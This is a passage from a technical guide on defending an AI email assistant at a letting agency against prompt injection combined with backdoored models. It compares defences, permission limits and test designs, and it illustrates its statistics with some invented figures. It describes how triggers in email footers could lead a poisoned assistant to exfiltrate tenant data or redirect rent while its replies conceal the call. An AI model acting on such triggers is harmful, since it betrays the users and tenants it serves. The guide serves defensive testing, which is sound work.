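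The three models, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen3-Max, are now old, and newer models may need less help resisting this kind of attack. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted AgentDojo's attacks to another agent platform, where undefended versions of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all of them.

**AgentSentry has no results on poisoned models.** Its threat model excludes collusion by the model's provider, and its checks use the same model that runs the agent. It would probably miss a harmless-looking trigger in an e-mail footer, because it removes only text that the model identifies as an attempt at control. If the footer stays, the malicious call appears with both the original e-mail and the cleaned one, so AgentSentry finds no difference. A trigger in the user's request would make the call look like part of the user's task. AgentSentry has a better chance against a backdoor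 like Chen and colleagues', where the e-mail still contains an injected instruction, if the backdoored model reports that instruction when asked.

ClawGuard relies on rules instead. Before the agent uses any tool, its model drafts a list of the files, commands and websites the user's request should need, and the user confirms it. Software then checks every tool call, allowing what is on the list, blocking what a rule forbids and asking the user about the rest. It also removes recognisable secrets, such as access keys, from outgoing calls.

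ClawGuard made the most difference when the attacker's text was in a tool's description or replies, or in a skill file, which adds an ability to the agent. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the five models Zhao and colleagues tested. Task Shield is an earlier defence that checks whether each action serves the user's request.

| Benchmark | No defence | Task Shield | ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
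| SkillInject: skill files | 34.3% | 24.8% | 8.3% |
| MCPTox: tool descriptions | 37.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| MCPSecurityBench: tools and their replies | 23.4% | 10.4% | 5.4% |

These averages hide large differences. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 61% to 69% of the time on DeepSeek-V3.2 but at most 10% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. ClawGuard had little room for improvement on injections in web pages and local files. According to the paper's introduction, it stopped all of these injections on every model, but the detailed results include two slightly lower figures, 99.1% and 99.8%.

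In the security tests, the software automatically rejected every request for approval. When it did the same on harmless tasks, agents kept 87% of their usual performance, and only 79% on web tasks. They kept 95% when the user could approve up to three actions per task. A firm that allows such approvals may not get the attack rates in the table, because Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how many malicious calls a real user would approve.

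The ClawGuard study also excluded attacks on a model's fine-tuning, so it has no results on backdoored models either. ClawGuard's design looks more promising against backdoors than AgentSentry's, because ordinary software makes most of the decisions. Its weak point is that the agent's own model drafts the task rules. A backdoored model could draft rules that allow the attacker's website, and the user would have to notice. The operator also writes baseline rules that neither the model nor the user can override. A firm worried about backdoors should put its most important limits in those rules.

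### Permissions for the letting agency's assistant

The agency could change its assistant's permissions without knowing whether the model has a backdoor, as long as the mail server, the gateway or other software enforces the changes.

| Current permission | Change | What it prevents | Useful work it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends e-mail to any address | Sends only to contacts in the agency's records; staff approve the rest | Sending tenants' data to a stranger unnoticed | New enquirers wait for a reply |
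| Reads the whole inbox | Reads only the conversation it is answering | Collecting many tenants' data at once | It can't use facts from other conversations |
| Opens bank details and passport copies | These move to a system it can't reach | Stealing the most damaging data | Staff handle refunds and identity checks |
| Attaches any file | Staff add attachments | Copying whole documents | An extra step for routine forms |
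| Opens any web page | A separate agent without tenant data does the searching | Hiding tenants' data in a web request | Searches can't draw on the tenant's file |
| Shows drafts with live images | Shows drafts as plain text | Data leaving when a draft opens, as in EchoLeak | Staff can't preview the layout |
| Deletes messages permanently | Moves them to a folder that staff empty | Losing the inbox | Some tidying up |
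| Holds a permanent mailbox password | Gets a short-lived pass for each task | Reuse of a stolen password | Set-up work and occasional interruptions |

The list of permitted recipients has to come from the agency's own records. If the software approved anyone who had written to the inbox, an attacker could get on the list by sending an e-mail.

Moving the bank details and passport copies is probably the best first step, because it protects them even if every other control fails. Restricting recipients comes next, since it closes the assistant's most direct way of sending data out. Limiting the assistant to one conversation at a time has a bigger drawback, because tenants often refer to things they wrote about months ago. The agency could let staff add an older conversation by hand when the assistant needs it.

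Suppose the roofer's quotation now arrives with a trigger in its footer, and the backdoored assistant tries to send tenants' details to an outside address. But the assistant can see only the roofer's conversation, and the mail server holds the message for approval because the address isn't in the agency's records. The held message also gives the staff a reason to investigate the model.

Some harm is still possible within these limits. The assistant could tell a tenant to pay next month's rent into the attacker's account. The tenant is a permitted recipient, and the message contains no stolen data, so none of the controls in the table would stop it. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in ClawGuard. Six skill-file attacks got past it by biasing the agent's work without a suspicious tool call, for example by making the agent give certain websites a high score. To address the rent problem,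 the agency could have software insert its account number from a fixed record and hold any message in which the assistant has written a different one.

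## Testing a deployment against the combined attack

After changing its assistant's permissions, the letting agency can have an assessor test the new limits by replacing the vendor's model with a deliberately backdoored one. This shows what would happen if the vendor's model had a backdoor. No test can show that the vendor's model is free of backdoors, because nobody knows which trigger to try. The vendor would have to supply the backdoored model, since it has the training data and the original weights.

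### Setting up a safe test

The assessor builds a copy of the assistant with the same system prompt, tools, permissions and defences, on an isolated network. The mail server and websites are imitations, and the tenants are invented. Each tenant's record contains a unique dummy secret, such as a fake account number. If that secret appears in outgoing traffic, the assessor knows which record leaked.

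The target action should be harmless but follow the same route as a real theft, for example sending one dummy record to a test mailbox inside the copy. No legitimate task uses that mailbox, so any message to it counts as a successful attack, even if the model has altered the account number.

The assessor should judge success from the tool and network logs. The agent's reply is poor evidence, since the backdoored models' replies in *SilentCall* never mentioned the malicious call, and a reply can also report sending something that wasn't sent. It helps to log separately when the model requests the call, when the software executes it and when the message arrives. A limit on recipients should stop messages from arriving, but the agency would want to know if the model is still requesting the calls.

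Before any attack, the assessor should openly ask the agent to perform the target action. An agent that can't use the send tool will have an attack success rate of 0% whether or not it resists the injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a similar check in the AgentDojo benchmark, where the agent receives the attacker's task as an ordinary request. In *AgentDojo*, Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the more capable models of the time tended to be easier to attack. They suggest that weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

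The assessor should restore the mailbox and the agent's memory after every run, so that one run can't affect the next, and delete the backdoored model at the end so that nobody deploys it by mistake.

If the vendor won't supply a backdoored model, the assessor can replace the model with a small program that requests the forbidden call whenever a test phrase appears, much as Feng and colleagues altered one component's output in *BackdoorAgent*. This substitute tests the mail server, gateway and approval screen against the worst case, but it can't show how often a real model would make the call.

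### The four-cell comparison

To isolate the combined effect, the assessor needs two models and two versions of the roofer's e-mail. Both models start from the same weights and train for the same number of steps on the same tasks, but some of one model's training examples are poisoned. One e-mail contains an injected instruction with the trigger, and the other has harmless text of similar length in the same place.

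Hu and colleagues used both controls this requires. They gave their poisoned models the same tasks with a neutral identifier in place of the trigger, and they gave clean models the tasks with the trigger.

The table shows invented attack success rates for the letting agency, with 300 runs per cell. The first two rows count calls the model requested, and the last row counts messages that arrived.

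| Defence | Clean model, harmless text | Clean model, injected text | Poisoned model, harmless text | Poisoned model, injected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 2% | 74% |
| Instruction-hierarchy training | 0% | 1% | 2% | 70% |
| Limit on recipients | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without a defence, the effects in percentage points are:

effect of injected text alone = 12 − 0 = 12

effect of poisoning alone = 2 − 0 = 2

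interaction = 74 − 12 − 2 + 0 = 60

If the two effects only added up, the combined attack would succeed 14% of the time. The other 60 percentage points of its success rate appear only when the poisoned model processes the injected text. With 300 independent runs per cell, the margin of error on this interaction is about ±6 points, so chance can't explain an effect this large.

A vendor that tested only the clean model would report that instruction-hierarchy training had cut successful attacks from 12% to 1%. Against the poisoned model, the same training has almost no effect, and the interaction rises to 67 points. The limit on recipients works in every cell because it doesn't depend on the model.

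The clean model has to be fine-tuned too. Suppose the original model, before any fine-tuning, obeyed the injection 4% of the time, the clean fine-tuned model 12% and the poisoned model 74%. Someone who compared the poisoned model with the original would attribute a 70-point increase to the poison, but 8 of those points come from ordinary fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues' before-and-after results on environment poisoning lack this control.

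A further test that injects the instruction without the trigger would show whether the poisoned model follows injected instructions only when the trigger is present or has become more likely to follow them in general.

### When success rates are close to 100%

The interaction is hard to measure if one part of the attack already works nearly every time. Suppose a stronger injection succeeds 95% of the time on the clean model, and poisoning alone produces a leak 10% of the time. Even if the combined attack never fails, the calculation gives 100 − 95 − 10 + 0 = −5 points. The result is negative because the combined rate can't exceed 100%, so it isn't evidence that the two parts interfere with each other. The assessor should repeat the comparison with a weaker injection or a defence switched on, so that the clean model's rate is well below 100%.

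A published result has the same problem. Boisvert, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *DoomArena*, attacked web agents with instructions hidden in advertisements. On a copy of Reddit, banner advertisements succeeded 80.7% of the time against an agent running GPT-4o, pop-ups 97.4%, and both together 98.2%. The paper concludes that combining attacks "amplifies the vulnerability". But if the two attacks worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

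1 − (1 − 0.807) × (1 − 0.974) ≈ 99.5%

The observed rate is slightly lower, so this result is no evidence that the attacks strengthen each other.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the assessor runs the attack 300 times against the limit on recipients and nothing gets through. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result:

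upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, this gives about 1%, the same as the 3/n rule used earlier. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs.

The runs have to be independent. If the 300 runs consist of 30 different e-mails tried ten times each, and each e-mail either always works or never does, the assessor has only 30 independent observations and the bound is 9.5%. Results on agents can be nearly that uneven, as they were for the file-deleting backdoor of Syros and colleagues. Trying many different e-mails is therefore better than repeating a few.

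Results also vary from one backdoored model to another. Hu and colleagues trained their largest model three times with the same share of poison. With the injected trigger, the share of requests that produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three models. An assessor who trains only one backdoored model might get a weak one, so training two or three would be better if the vendor can afford it.

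**The bound doesn't cover an unknown trigger.** The assessor knows the trigger only because the vendor planted it for the test. The result measures how well the defences hold against that backdoor under the conditions tested. It can't rule out a different backdoor in the model the agency uses.

### Repeated exposure

An agent may encounter an attack many times. If each exposure independently has a probability p of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak in k exposures is

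1 − (1 − p)^k

| Chance per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If an attack fails in all 300 test runs, its true success rate could still be almost 1%. At that rate, an attacker who sent 100 e-mails would have a 63% chance of causing at least one leak. The same calculation applies to steps within a task. If a trigger stays in the agent's context for ten steps and has a 5% chance of working at each, the chance of a leak during the task is 40%.

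Real exposures are often not independent, so the formula can be far off. In tests by Hu and colleagues, the largest model issued the attacker's command in 1.8% of individual tries with the injected trigger. The formula predicts that about 44% of requests would produce the command at least once in 32 tries, but only 10.5% did.

The likely reason is that some requests are far more likely than others to set off the backdoor. Suppose one request in ten has an 18% chance of working on each try, and the rest never work. The average is still 1.8% per try, but after 32 tries only about 10% of requests have produced the command. The published averages also combine three trained models of different strengths, which would widen the gap.

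The formula can also give too low an estimate. An attacker who sees one e-mail fail can change the next, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. The assessor can partly account for this in AgentDojo by trying several attacks on the same task and counting a success if any works. Instead of using the formula, the assessor can also simulate a week of e-mails many times and count the weeks with at least one leak.

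### What the public benchmarks measure

The first version of AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. It pairs each task with each of the attacker goals in the same setting, which gives 629 test cases. Ordinary code compares the state of the simulation before and after each run to check, for instance, whether the agent sent an e-mail. Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures: how many tasks the agent completes without an attack, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker achieves their goal.

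AgentDojo's standard tests contain injected instructions but no backdoor triggers. Its stock attacks may also be too weak for current models, as the *ClawGuard* results suggest.

Newer benchmarks test injections in other ways. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 19 models on 40 tasks, with and without attacks. It used 56 injected instructions and made 26,220 attack runs. *StepGuard* (2026) describes AgentDyn, which has longer tasks, some of which include helpful instructions from third parties, so a defence that ignores every instruction in data would do badly on it. AgentHarm instead tests whether an agent refuses openly malicious requests.

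DoomArena is more useful for a combined test because it attaches to existing test environments instead of supplying its own tasks. The tester specifies which component the attacker controls, which attack to use and what counts as success. The ServiceNow researchers used it in *Malice in Agentland* to put triggers into web pages that their poisoned agents visited. However, the "combined" attacks in the *DoomArena* paper pair two attacks made while the agent is running, such as a dishonest customer and a malicious product catalogue. The paper tested them on ordinary models, not poisoned ones.

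Chu surveyed work up to April 2026 and found that none of ten agent-security benchmarks tested dormant triggers or attacks that carry over between sessions. *MemoryDojo* does cover attacks that persist through an agent's memory. *BackdoorAgent* comes closer to testing the combined attack and logs every stage of the agent's work, but it alters only one component at a time, so it doesn't test a poisoned model together with a prompt injection.

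None of these benchmarks supplies the four-cell comparison. Of the two research groups that combined poisoned models with injected instructions, Chen and colleagues used no tools, and Boisvert and colleagues left out the clean fine-tuned control. For now, assessors have to build the test themselves, perhaps with AgentDojo's simulated office or DoomArena's attack tools.

### What the test report should state

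The report should identify the exact model files, system prompt, tools, permissions and defences, so the agency can tell when a change has made the results outdated. It should describe what the attacker controlled and knew, and how the vendor made the backdoored model. For each cell, it should give the number of runs, the number of different e-mails, and the success rate with its margin of error. The trigger and injected text are better kept in a restricted appendix.

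The report should also give the agent's task success rate alongside the attack success rate. In one *DoomArena* test, a GPT-4o judge stopped every banner attack on the Reddit copy, but the agent completed none of its tasks under attack because the judge ended each task when it detected a problem. Anyone who could buy a banner could therefore stop the agent from working. Without an attack, the judge lowered task success only from 21.2% to 18.6%. The report should also include the false-positive rate on harmless tasks, which Chu found missing from most published evaluations.

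Several mistakes can make a system look safer than it is:

- **The agent never reads the injected text.** A run in which the agent didn't open the e-mail is no evidence that it would have resisted. AgentDojo records which tool calls each task requires, so that testers can place the injection where the agent will look.
- **The attacks never change.** A developer can easily build a defence that stops a fixed list of attacks. Chu recommends also testing with an attacker who can query the defended system and revise the attack.
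- **A language model judges the results.** An injection that fools the agent may also fool the judge, as Debenedetti and colleagues warn. *INFUSE* uses GPT-4o mini as a judge for one of its measures, although that model is also one of the 19 under test, and so its researchers checked the judge's reliability in two ways.
- **The test copy lacks some of the real tools.** Syros and colleagues built a backdoor that worked only when a particular tool was available.

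Leaving out runs can distort a result in either direction. For the combined attack on customer-service agents, *DoomArena* counts only trials in which the conditions for both attacks occurred. GPT-4o's attack success rate was 70.8% in those trials, compared with 34.8% for the malicious catalogue alone. But the model's task success rate without any attack differed between the two sets of results, at 43.4% and 51.3%, which suggests that the two sets cover different tasks. Some of the increase may come from the choice of trials. An assessor who excludes runs should say how many and why, and give the rate with them included.
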